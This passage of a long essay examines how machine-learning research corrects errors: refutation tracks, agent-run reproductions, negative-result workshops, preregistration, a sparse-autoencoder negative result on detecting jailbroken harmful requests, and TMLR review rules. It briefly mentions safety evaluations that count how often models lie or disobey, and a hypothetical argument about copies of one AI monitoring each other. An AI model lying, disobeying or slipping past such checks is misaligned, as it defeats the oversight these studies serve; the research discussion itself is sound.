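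The dispute over model collapse shows how a critique can accept a result and still reject the conclusion drawn from it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that generative models deteriorate when each generation learns from the output of the one before. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers do not throw away old data when they add new data. When they trained successive models, performance deteriorated if synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed roughly stable if synthetic data was added to it.

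A toy calculation shows why. Let each "model" be an estimate of an average, made from $T$ new data points with variance $\sigma^2$. If each generation sees only data generated from the previous estimate, the sampling errors add up, and after $n$ generations the expected squared error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}\,n .$$

If each generation instead averages all the data so far, the newest batch is only $1/n$ of the total. Its sampling error therefore moves the estimate by only $1/n$ as much, which gives

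$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma^2}{T}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

After 100 generations the error is 100 times its starting value in the first case and about 1.6 times in the second. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same bound for linear regression, and Apratim Dey and David Donoho extended it to a wider class of models.

The original finding therefore holds under its own assumption, but it does not imply that future models will collapse. The critique, in turn, assumes that developers keep the old data and continue to train on all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues also overstate the contrast when they write that earlier researchers trained models only on the latest model's output. In one version of their experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data, and the model deteriorated only slightly.

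### Objections, and what the conferences have done

Critics of the proposal worry that it would reward hostility. A researcher could build a career on attacking rivals, and the significance criterion makes this worse by rewarding attacks on the most famous papers. But errors in famous papers also do the most damage. Schaeffer and colleagues rely on the other criteria to keep out nitpicking and personal attacks, and on the right of reply.

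Refutations can be wrong too. One group reported that a defence against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues propose guarding against such errors with strict review and possibly several rounds of discussion between critics and reviewers.

A refutations track would add to reviewers' workload, which the proposal does not list among its drawbacks. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the shortage of qualified reviewers as a reason conferences cannot catch errors before publication. But the track would need the same reviewers, and each submission would take them more work because they would have to understand two papers and weigh the original authors' reply. A small pilot, which the proposal suggests, could measure this extra work.

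The researchers proposing the track also have a personal stake in the outcome. Three of the five main disputes they describe involve critiques they wrote themselves, including those on model collapse and brain-like networks. Their sample submission, another of their own critiques, re-examines min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word. ICLR had selected the min-p paper for an oral presentation in 2025 on the strength of its claimed gains in quality and diversity. Using the original data and code, the proposers found that the paper had left out part of its human ratings, and that min-p's advantage on benchmarks disappeared when they tuned competing methods equally. This experience may lead them to overestimate how many researchers would write for such a track, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

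None of the three conferences appears to have adopted the proposal by December 2026. NeurIPS has a core track for reproducibility that year but no track for refutations. The MLRC can take many of the experimental critiques, provided that reproducibility is their central focus, but it has no obvious place for purely conceptual ones. Carlini made a conceptual critique in 2020 of InstaHide, a scheme for hiding private training data. He objected that its designers never defined privacy, so nobody could show that they had failed to provide it. Such an objection needs no experiment, and much criticism of alignment research takes the same form.

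### Reproduction by coding agents

In July 2026 Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints, began a much larger exercise with AI agents that write and run code. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited participants to choose a paper, point an agent at it and publish a log of what the agent tried. An automated judge checked each log. The first 750 people to join and apply could each get $20 of computing credit.

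Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The largest of the early student editions had covered 173 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and at least one claim that an agent had falsified or contested in 23%. About 12% of the papers (266) reproduced in full.

Many of the remaining papers may be sound, because some lacked code or data and agents often ran experiments at a reduced scale. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so the disagreement seen among student reports persists. Agents have made it easy to attempt a first reproduction, but someone still has to work out whether a failed attempt failed because of the paper or the agent. If even a small share of the contested claims became formal refutations, a conference would need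 hundreds of expert reviews to settle them.

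## Negative results and preregistered studies

Students and coding agents can only reproduce published claims, and most failed experiments are never published. Researchers write up their successes and drop their failures, or reviewers reject the failures. This publication bias makes ideas look better in the published record than they are.

Suppose a field tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are sound. Its experiments have a power of 0.8, so a sound idea has an 80% chance of passing. The false-positive rate is 0.05, so one unsound idea in twenty passes by luck.

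| | Experiment succeeds | Experiment fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound ideas | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Unsound ideas | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All ideas | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

If only the successes appear in print, readers see 125 papers, and 45 of them (36%) are wrong. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. With $\pi$ for the share of ideas that are sound, $\alpha$ for the false-positive rate and $1-\beta$ for the power, the share of wrong papers is

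$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi)+(1-\beta)\pi} .$$

If half of the ideas were sound, about 6% of the successes would be wrong. But a reader who sees only the successes can't tell what share of the field's ideas were sound.

Publishing the 875 failures would show readers how far to trust the successes, though it would not correct the 45 false papers. The expected success rate is $0.05 + 0.75\pi$, so readers who saw that 12.5% of all experiments succeeded could work out that about one idea in ten is sound and that roughly a third of the successes are false. The failures are also more reliable than the successes, since only 20 of the 875 (2.3%) concern a sound idea. A group about to test one of the 855 unsound ideas could avoid repeating the work.

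The gain from publishing negative results is larger when several groups test the same idea. If ten groups independently test an unsound idea, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a false positive. Readers who find that result will probably believe it unless they also find the other groups' negative results.

These numbers are only illustrative. Many machine-learning papers report no significance test, and "success" usually means beating a baseline, which is easy if the baseline is badly tuned. Psychology has better measurements. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the replications did.

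### Two workshops for failures

The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB) workshops started at NeurIPS in 2020 and moved to ICLR for 2025 and 2026. Their organisers hold that "there is more to machine learning research than tables with bold numbers", where bold usually marks the best score. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, Blaas, DCosta and colleagues name promoting "slow science" as a goal of the series.

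In 2020 ICBINB preferred papers that explained why a new approach had failed, but it also accepted an unexplained failure if the authors showed why it mattered to others. The 2026 rules are stricter. ICBINB now asks for a clearly specified problem, a solution from earlier literature, a measured account of what went wrong, and an investigation of the cause that "ideally" finds an answer. Reviewers also judge clarity, rigour, novelty, reproducibility and the discussion of limitations. One prize goes to the most surprising negative result and another to the best-explained paper.

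This template is better suited to a published method that performed worse than expected than to a researcher's own new idea that failed, although the organisers invite both. Full papers have four pages, but authors who can't supply everything in the template may submit a two-page "tiny paper", which needs only a challenge and a description of the negative outcome. The theme for 2026 was the limits of large language models, and the suggested topics included failures of safety training and models that drift from their intended goals after deployment.

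One of the papers that ICBINB (2020) accepted in its first year is close to pure argument. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, by Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh, concerns a popular way of spotting unfamiliar inputs, which a safe system would need to do before acting on them. A model learns the probability density of its training data, and developers treat any input with a low density as an anomaly. In practice such models sometimes gave higher densities to images of a quite different kind from those they had learned from. Many researchers blamed imperfect training. Le Lan and Dinh argued that even a perfect model would not solve the problem, because density depends on how one chooses to describe the data. If $f$ is an invertible re-description of a single number $x$, then

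$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{|f'(x)|} .$$

A bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a density of about 0.40 at $x=0$ and 0.0044 at $x=3$, so the second point looks 90 times less likely. If we describe each point by its percentile instead, the density becomes 1 everywhere and neither point stands out, though the data haven't changed. A detector based on density therefore relies on an unstated assumption about which description is right. After the workshop, the paper also appeared in the journal *Entropy*.

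The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP began in 2020 and covers natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text and speech. Its seventh edition was due in Budapest in late October 2026, alongside the large NLP conference EMNLP. Its organisers are unusually specific about what makes a failure informative. They are interested in a method that did not work if many practitioners would think it reasonable to try and the authors offer at least a hypothesis about why it failed. They also want reports of trivial baselines that do suspiciously well, components that contribute less than their inventors reported, and results that change with the hardware or the random starting point, as well as theoretical arguments that a method should not be expected to work.

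*If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*, a paper by Constantine Lignos and Marjan Kamyab from the first edition, began as a failed attempt to match the results of a popular software toolkit. The task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Models do this by labelling each word as the beginning of a name, the inside of one, or neither, and they sometimes produce impossible sequences, such as an "inside" with no beginning. Lignos and Kamyab found that two scoring programs treated these sequences differently. On the standard English test set, one program gave scores about 0.5 points higher than the other for the same output. A gain of half a point on that test set could be taken as progress, so some published comparisons may reflect differences between scoring programs rather than between methods.

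Authors could submit up to four pages directly to the 2026 workshop, or bring reviews from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the main NLP conferences. They could also attach the reviews from an earlier rejection. Only the organisers see these, so they can consider revisions without prejudicing the new reviewers. In another new step, authors whose papers are accepted nominate the work that reported the original positive result, and the organisers try to bring both sides together for a discussion. This is similar to the right of reply in the proposal for a refutations track, but on a much smaller scale.

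Both workshops last one day, but their papers can have a more permanent place in the literature than most workshop papers. The NLP workshop publishes its papers in proceedings, with a non-archival option for short abstracts of work that has appeared elsewhere. Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), the series that also publishes ICML, published the 2025 ICBINB papers as a volume, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2025). When the ICBINB organisers invited papers for 2026, they had not decided whether to offer archival publication, but they promised a non-archival track either way. A four-page workshop paper still brings its author much less credit than a main-conference paper, so the people most likely to write one are those who need the credit least or who have already done the work for another purpose.

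### Reviewing the plan before the result

Workshops for failures depend on researchers choosing to write them up. They also don't address a second source of error: researchers can try one analysis after another until something works. If this raises the false-positive rate in the example from 0.05 to 0.2, the 900 unsound ideas produce 180 false successes instead of 45, and 69% of the published successes are wrong.

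Preregistration, which means fixing the hypothesis and analysis in public before the results are known, is meant to prevent this. In a stronger form, the registered report, reviewers judge the plan and the journal commits to publishing the outcome whatever it is. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

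Machine-learning researchers first tried preregistration on a small scale, at a computer vision workshop whose papers are collected in CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019). A larger pilot followed at NeurIPS, where Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, asked for papers without experimental results. Authors had to make their case from theory or past evidence and describe the experiments they would run after acceptance. Reviewers assessed the reasoning and the design, since there were no scores to compare. For empirical work, this is about as close as a machine-learning venue has come to judging a paper on its argument.

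The organisers repeated the workshop in 2021 after a number of requests, according to NeurIPS. *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the organisers' guide to that edition, sets out the timetable. Authors submitted proposals of up to five pages by 19 September, responded to reviews in early October and received decisions on 22 October. Those whose proposals were accepted presented them at the workshop on 13 December and had until 7 May 2022, after a one-week extension, to submit the full paper with results. The second review was meant only to check that they had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the plan.

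The organisers accepted ten proposals in 2021, but only three appear with results in the proceedings listed in dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (2021). The proceedings of the first NeurIPS edition, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 full papers, though not every accepted proposal reached print. Chase Dowling gave a talk at that workshop on *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* (2020) and described the results as forthcoming, but the volume does not include them.

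A completion rate of 30% weakens the format's main promise. The organisers had to publish accepted studies even if the results were negative, but authors did not have to finish them. If authors were more likely to give up when early runs looked bad, publication bias returned at the second stage. They may instead have run out of time or published elsewhere. The one advantage over an ordinary conference is that anyone can see that seven results are missing.

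Neither edition contributed much to safety research. Judging by the titles, the papers closest to it were on robustness and on how models handle unfamiliar data.

### Why the format did not spread

The trials had apparently changed nobody's habits by 2023, as Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) observed in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*. They present the case for and against preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, and several of the sceptic's points probably explain the lack of interest.

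Speed is one obstacle to preregistration in machine learning. A clinical trial takes years, so spending a few weeks reviewing its design adds little delay, but many machine-learning experiments take less time than the review would. Defenders of preregistration reply that experiments are getting more expensive as models grow, and that early criticism can prevent a wasted run. But while this saves computing, it adds work for reviewers, who have to look at the same project twice, and conferences are already short of reviewers.

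Shared datasets cause a different problem for preregistration. Medical trials have a clear point for registration, before the first patient receives treatment. Most NLP papers use data that has been public for years, so a researcher can look at it, see which hypothesis holds and then register that one. Collecting new test data for every study would prevent this, and might be good for the field anyway, but few papers do it.

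A lot of useful research also has no hypothesis to register. Søgaard and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Telmo Pires and colleagues tested a language model trained on many languages. Pires and colleagues found that what the model learned in one language carried over to others, even across different scripts, and best between languages with similar grammar. The researchers could hardly have listed those patterns in advance. Preregistration need not apply to such exploratory work, but if it becomes a sign of quality, supervisors will steer students towards predictable questions. Preregistration could also increase publication bias if reviewers still prefer positive results and so researchers register only what they expect to succeed.

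Career incentives must have mattered too. An author at the 2021 workshop published an idea in December, when anyone else could pursue it, and waited until the following summer or later for a paper in a workshop volume. They could have submitted the same experiments to ICML in January. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer had argued that registered reports could give slow science a firmer footing in NLP. That would require guaranteed publication at a venue employers respect, which neither NeurIPS nor ICML offered in its main track.

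### Experiments on AI agents

The idea of preregistration returned in 2026 for a narrower kind of study. Researchers now put language models through experiments designed for people, such as economic games and moral dilemmas, to learn how the models behave. Many safety evaluations similarly place a model in a staged scenario and count how often it lies or disobeys. Vaccaro's paper, in ICML's 2026 position-paper programme, argues that such experiments need preregistration even more than experiments on human subjects do.

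Experiments that prompt language models give researchers many choices and cost almost nothing to rerun. A researcher can change the prompt's wording, the model, its randomness setting, the number of retries or the treatment of refusals, and see the effect in seconds for pennies. A psychologist trying as many variations would have to recruit and pay new participants each time. Ordinary benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but a fixed test set and a standard metric limit the choices.

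Vaccaro illustrates how much a finding can depend on experimental choices using anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions. Each version produced an index that is positive if estimates move towards the anchor, 0 if the anchor has no effect and negative if they move away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' results ranged from below 0 to above 1. By choosing which versions to report, a researcher could conclude that language models share the human bias, that they don't, or that they have the opposite one.

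Some of that spread must reflect real differences between models and questions, which the demonstration does not separate from the effects of arbitrary choices of method. Vaccaro presents it as an illustration and takes no view on whether the bias exists. The demonstration does establish that a single reported version is weak evidence.

The proposed template asks researchers to register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding answers and the main statistical test. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This requirement addresses the easiest way to cheat, which is to experiment freely and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro accepts that it depends on honesty, since a researcher can run a whole study in an afternoon and register it afterwards without anyone else knowing.

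John Horton and colleagues had tied the value of preregistration to the high cost of traditional experiments. When an experiment takes 30 seconds and a dollar, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro answers that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try versions until one works and readers never see the others. Other critics think publishing the code is enough, since anyone can cheaply rerun the experiment. Vaccaro replies that rerunning the code only confirms the version the researchers chose to publish. That is right, but if 2,430 versions are cheap to run, a researcher can also run them all and publish the whole distribution, and a sceptic can extend it. Vaccaro allows for this by suggesting that researchers register the full grid of versions and a rule for summarising it. For inexpensive experiments, publishing the full grid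 probably prevents most selective reporting, and registration adds a little more protection. Registration matters more when each run is expensive, such as when researchers have to train a model to test a hypothesis about training.

### The case of sparse autoencoders

One of the most consequential negative results in recent safety research went through none of these venues. It concerned sparse autoencoders, for several years the most popular tool in interpretability. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

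$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Here $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are directions the autoencoder learns, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of entry $i$. Nearly all of these strengths are zero at any one time. Researchers hoped that each entry, or latent, would match a concept a person could name. Safety teams could then look for latents that stand for deception or harmful intent.

Nobody knows a model's "true" concepts, so it is hard to check whether an autoencoder has found them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore tested whether autoencoders were useful for a practical task. They tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). They had 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples, which were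 drawn from other datasets and disguised with jailbreaks absent from the training examples.

The team compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. They expected the probe to do better on familiar data and the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

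The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks and datasets. A classifier using the best single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it fitted the familiar data well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 lower after the chat training.

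The autoencoder did help in one way. One of its latents tracked question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar accidental clues before the main comparison, so the linear probes also benefited from the autoencoder. Because the probe was already nearly perfect, the autoencoder could at best have matched it. The experiment is good evidence that a simple linear probe is enough for this task, but much weaker evidence about tasks without labelled examples.

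Smith and colleagues considered the result too weak to justify a change of direction by itself. But other groups had reported similarly disappointing results from using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, and the few successes tended to be in niche settings. The team deprioritised fundamental research on the method and turned to other subjects, including how to interpret models that reason at length before answering. It also suggested that the field had invested too much in autoencoders.

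They published all this on the Alignment Forum, in a collection of shorter pieces that they thought unsuited to a paper. Google DeepMind had used the same format for an earlier update, with replications and negative results that did not "meet our bar for a paper". The 2025 findings would have fitted ICBINB's template quite well. But a well-known team whose posts the whole field reads gains little from a four-page workshop paper, which would also have had no room for advice on where others should put their effort. Since 2026, such a team can also submit to the Alignment Journal, which invites negative results.

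A parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), did go through peer review and appeared in ICML's main proceedings. It compared autoencoders with ordinary probes on a wide range of datasets and found that the autoencoders rarely did better. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind post. A main conference will evidently accept a negative result if it is broad, carefully controlled and about a fashionable method. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that autoencoders repeatedly seemed to have an advantage, which disappeared once the team tried hard to find a strong competing method. A less persistent group could have stopped at any of those points and published a positive result.

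Early in 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* described negative results on practical tasks as surprisingly few. A year later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) cited a growing number of negative results as its motivation. On artificial data with known true features, the autoencoders recovered 9% of those features.

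## Transactions on Machine Learning Research: the rules of review

TMLR asks reviewers to judge a study's correctness and not its importance, whereas preregistration changes when they judge it. The preregistration workshop at NeurIPS in December 2021 hosted a talk about TMLR. The founding editors announced the journal at the same conference and opened it to submissions on 24 March 2022 (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, *TMLR is now accepting submissions*, 2022). Publication began that June (ISSN Portal, *Transactions on machine learning research*).

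### The case for a journal without deadlines

In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Yoshua Bengio had already argued for a fast journal. Bengio, who sat on the ICLR board and the NeurIPS advisory board, ran a group that published at so many conferences that it faced a deadline roughly every two months. Students sometimes asked him two months before a deadline what they could finish in time. Researchers sent rejected papers to the next conference and drew new reviewers, so a paper would eventually get in by luck. Every conference needed good reviewers in the same few weeks, so area chairs struggled to find suitable ones. Bengio wanted authors to submit to a journal first, and conferences to choose their programmes from the papers it accepted. Authors would then have a reason to keep improving a paper instead of rushing it out.

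TMLR is the journal half of that plan. It takes new papers of about conference length, while its older sister journal, the Journal of Machine Learning Research, also takes extended versions of conference papers. TMLR's stated reason for putting correctness ahead of significance is to help researchers discuss "topics that may not yet be accepted in mainstream venues" but could matter later. The reasoning is sound, since reviewers' judgments of significance depend heavily on what the field already values. The journal also promises longer exchanges between authors and reviewers, with flexible timelines and no fixed length for papers.

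TMLR still needs enough editors and reviewers. Hadsell and colleagues started with over 1,500 reviewers and over 150 action editors, who do the work of a conference's area chairs, and put the journal's capacity at 150 submissions a month. At the journal's current default quotas of 12 papers a year for an editor and six for a reviewer, 150 editors can handle 150 papers a month and 1,500 reviewers could give three reviews each to 250, so the number of editors sets the limit. If submissions exceeded capacity, the founders planned to close the journal to new papers for a while rather than accept slower reviews or heavier workloads.

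### The two questions

TMLR reviewers answer two yes-or-no questions. The first, as worded in TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, is "Are the claims made in the submission supported by accurate, convincing and clear evidence?" The second is whether "at least some individuals in TMLR's audience" would be interested in the findings. In TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the editors have since moved clarity from the first question to the second, where it refers to how well the paper communicates its findings. Poor writing counts against a paper only if it materially hinders understanding.

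The evidence question matters more. If a claim goes beyond the evidence, the authors must either add evidence or narrow the claim. Suppose a paper claims that a training method makes language models more honest, but its experiments cover only two small models answering trivia questions. A conference reviewer would probably call the evaluation limited and lower the score. At TMLR the authors can limit the claim to small models and trivia, which the existing experiments may well support, and save weeks of computing.

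The interest criterion is deliberately easy to meet. Reviewers who are unsure whether a paper meets it should assume that it does. They may not reject a paper because it doesn't set a benchmark record or because its method isn't new enough, and TMLR avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel" in its criteria. Authors need only make clear that some researchers in their area could learn something from the paper. A paper that meets both criteria should be accepted even if its contribution is modest.

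TMLR still sets a minimum level of interest. In its example, reviewers can reject a class report that reruns a published paper's experiments if the report offers no general insight, even though the students learned something. TMLR also considers papers that AI wrote with little or no human involvement unlikely to pass, at least with current systems. A paper need not be novel, but reviewers should reject one that wrongly claims to be, on grounds of correctness.

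Under this policy, readers learn little from a paper's acceptance about whether it is worth their time. TMLR tries to solve this by judging importance separately, through certifications. "Featured" marks a paper that a leading conference would probably have chosen for a talk or other special attention. "Outstanding" is the equivalent of a best-paper award, and editors may give it a year or more after publication, which helps work whose value takes time to show. But editors award both labels on their own judgement of significance, so an unfashionable paper can be accepted and still go unnoticed.

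### From submission to decision

The example below is a hypothetical ten-page paper submitted on Monday 2 March 2026. The time limits come from TMLR's guidelines for action editors and reviewers, and from the journal's general policies.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The journal assigns an action editor, whom the authors can suggest | 1 week | 9 March |
| The action editor checks the paper and assigns at least three reviewers | 1 week | 16 March |
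| The reviewers submit their reviews | 2 weeks, or 4 if the paper is over 12 pages | 30 March |
| Authors and reviewers discuss the paper, and reviewers then recommend a decision | 2 to 4 weeks after the third review | 27 April |
| The action editor decides | 1 week | 4 May |

The nine-week total matches the target in TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The journal doesn't guarantee this timeline, and papers over 12 pages take longer.

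The action editor first decides whether to send the paper to reviewers. In 2022, TMLR allowed immediate rejection for poor quality, faulty format or a subject outside the journal's scope. It has since also allowed it when the journal lacks reviewers with the right expertise or the paper is unlikely to meet the acceptance criteria. If the paper goes forward, it appears without its authors' names on OpenReview, a website for peer review. Anyone with an account can comment there under their own name or volunteer to review.

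Authors see each review as it arrives, but the other reviewers and the public see none until all three are in. Reviewers give no score. They answer the two questions and list the changes they want, specifying which are critical for acceptance and which would only strengthen the paper. They must wait another two weeks before recommending a decision, so that they keep an open mind during the discussion. Authors can revise the paper as often as they need to in that time, whereas NeurIPS lets them reply but not revise. The action editor can also question the authors directly, which gives them a chance to answer the editor's doubts before the decision. The NeurIPS programme chairs refused to give authors that chance in 2025 for lack of time.

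The action editor can accept the paper, accept it with minor revisions or reject it. There is no "major revision" option, so a paper that needs a lot of work is rejected, but the editor indicates whether a substantially revised version would be welcome. The authors then make a new submission with a link to the old one and a description of the changes, and the editor can ask the same reviewers to return. The rejected version stays on OpenReview. Its authors may add their names to it, but then they can't resubmit the paper to TMLR.

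TMLR also limits how many papers each author may submit in a year. Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, set out the rule in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026). Every author starts the year with a budget of 2, and under TMLR's settings a paper with $a$ authors costs each of them

$$f(a) = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{a} j^{-p}} .$$

TMLR allows two papers a year to someone who always writes alone and nine to someone who always has eight co-authors. These limits make $p$ about 0.54. A solo paper counts as 1 toward its author's annual limit, a three-author paper as about 0.45 for each author, and a nine-author paper as 0.22. Reviewers and action editors get twice the limit.

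Two papers a year is plenty for someone doing slow work alone, but rejected papers also count against the budget. Because a resubmission is a new submission, one rejection and one resubmission would presumably use up a solo author's whole allowance. These settings also reward adding names to a paper. In the credit model Shah uses, the lead author of a nine-author paper gets about 35% of the credit, so nine such papers are worth about 3.2 solo papers, while a solo author may submit only two. Shah acknowledges that any setting with $p$ below 1 has this weakness, and presents it as a tradeoff for being more generous to collaborations.

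### A failed method and a slow proof

Suppose a researcher spends six months on a training penalty meant to stop chatbots from agreeing with users' mistakes, and it fails on all three models they try. A paper reporting this without explaining the failure would fall short of what NeurIPS asks for in negative-result work. TMLR doesn't name negative results among the papers it invites, but it does invite experimental studies that give new insight into how learning systems behave.

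If the paper claims that such penalties cannot work, the reviewers should answer no to the evidence question, because three models can't establish that. If it claims only that this penalty, at the strengths tested, did not reduce agreement in these models, the evidence may be sufficient. The researcher wouldn't have to explain the failure, but a careful reviewer would still want some sign that the code works, such as a run in which it reduces a habit known to respond to penalties.

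If the researcher narrows the claim to one program and three models, a reviewer may reasonably doubt that anyone would be interested. The rule to assume interest when in doubt helps, but the researcher should still explain why others might have tried the same penalty. The researcher could submit the paper to TMLR after presenting an earlier version at a non-archival workshop, but not after publishing the results in an archival volume such as ICBINB's 2025 proceedings.

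TMLR may save the doctoral student in the earlier example, who completes a proof on 31 December 2026 after two years, only a few weeks compared with ICML. It took no submissions between 2 December 2025 and 5 January 2026. If it pauses on the same dates this winter, the student can submit on 6 January 2027. For a 30-page paper, the stated limits would bring a decision by 24 March, less than six weeks before ICML's decisions are due, and any delay would narrow that lead. The bigger advantage is that the student could finish in any other month and submit without waiting for a deadline.

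Competition also matters less. If a rival posts a partial answer while the student is working, the student must acknowledge it and drop any claim to have been first, but lack of novelty alone is not a reason to reject the paper. The student could also have published a useful intermediate result in 2025, since TMLR accepts modest contributions. The final paper would then have to cite that result, because TMLR forbids authors to present their published results again.

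A proof is clearly evidence, but reviewers might not read it. Authors often put long proofs in an appendix, and TMLR lets reviewers decide whether to read appendices, which is surprising for a journal that judges correctness. The main text can be any length, so the student should probably put the whole proof there and accept a slower review.

### What counts as evidence for an argument

A purely conceptual paper about future AI, with no experiments or theorems, is harder to judge. Suppose its authors argue that copies of one AI system share the same flaws, so a company that uses them to check each other's work gains no safety by adding more copies. They predict that companies will soon rely on this arrangement for research too complex for people to follow, and conclude that companies should not do so.

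TMLR doesn't define evidence. Its policies rule out bold statements without "empirical or rigorous evidence", and "rigorous" seems to leave room for reasoning as well as data. The paper's central claim is conditional: if all the checkers are copies of the system under review, extra checkers add nothing. A reviewer can test this much as they would test a proof, by looking for a counterexample. If the copies' answers vary at random, and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a harmful plan, the chance that at least one of 20 objects is

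$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88 .$$

So the claim is false as it stands. The authors could fix it by adding the assumption that all copies respond alike, or by claiming only that copies give less protection than the same number of independent checkers. Either change would satisfy the evidence question without an experiment.

The prediction about companies needs evidence from what they already do. If there is little evidence, the authors have to drop the prediction or present it as a conjecture. The recommendation is even harder to support, because it depends on how much risk is acceptable, which neither a proof nor an experiment can settle. After these cuts the paper might well pass review, but it would have lost much of what made it urgent. That loss is reasonable when the forecasts are careless, but harder to justify when a possibility is serious enough to discuss and nobody can yet show how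 likely it is.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* would have had a decent chance under this reading, since much of it defines terms and describes what could happen under stated conditions. But it would have needed a sympathetic action editor, because the closest item in TMLR's scope is "new analytical frameworks that advance theoretical studies of practical learning methods", and an argument about systems that do not exist yet fits that only loosely. TMLR also tells action editors to consult the editors-in-chief if they suspect that a paper lacks technical depth. A conceptual paper can therefore fail before any reviewer considers the two questions.

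The journal gives no guidance on position papers in its scope, acceptance criteria or answers to common questions. It added surveys to its scope after 2022, and says they should draw new connections between existing work, identify trends or suggest open problems. Researchers can therefore submit conceptual work as a survey if there is already a literature to organise, but not if their argument has few predecessors. The evidence in such a survey is how fully and fairly it covers the literature.

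Venues that invite arguments have faced the same problem. In 2026, NeurIPS made it clearer that submissions to its position-paper track must support their positions with evidence, but acknowledged that standards for such papers are still forming. The Alignment Journal, which began the same year, welcomes theory and argument but sets a stricter test of a paper's value than TMLR does.

### Review without acceptance

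Researchers in natural language processing chose a different reform. Until 2021, each conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) organised its own reviewing. ACL Rolling Review now reviews papers for all of them. It grew out of a 2020 proposal, according to its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy*. Authors receive reviews and an area chair's summary, and can revise the paper for a later cycle. Once satisfied, they "commit" the paper and its reviews to a conference or workshop, whose programme chairs decide whether to accept it.

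At TMLR, the person who runs the review also makes the decision. In ACL Rolling Review, the conferences decide separately, so good reviews don't guarantee acceptance. Its reviewers also apply a different standard from TMLR's. *Yes-Yes-Yes* (2022), a study of how to collect data from ACL Rolling Review, describes the reviewing as "not impact-neutral" because reviewers consider a paper's likely audience and its relevance to the conferences. ACL came closer to TMLR's approach in 2023, when it used its review form to tell reviewers to set aside novelty and excitement while judging soundness, though it still asked about excitement separately.

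Despite its name, ACL Rolling Review requires authors to meet a deadline for each cycle. In April 2022, ACL Rolling Review's *A centralized reviewing service for ACL conferences* announced a six-week cycle. The cycle grew to eight weeks that October and to ten in May 2025, according to ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025). Individual conferences also depend on particular cycles. For its meeting in August 2027, ACL (2026) has set a reviewing deadline of 4 January.

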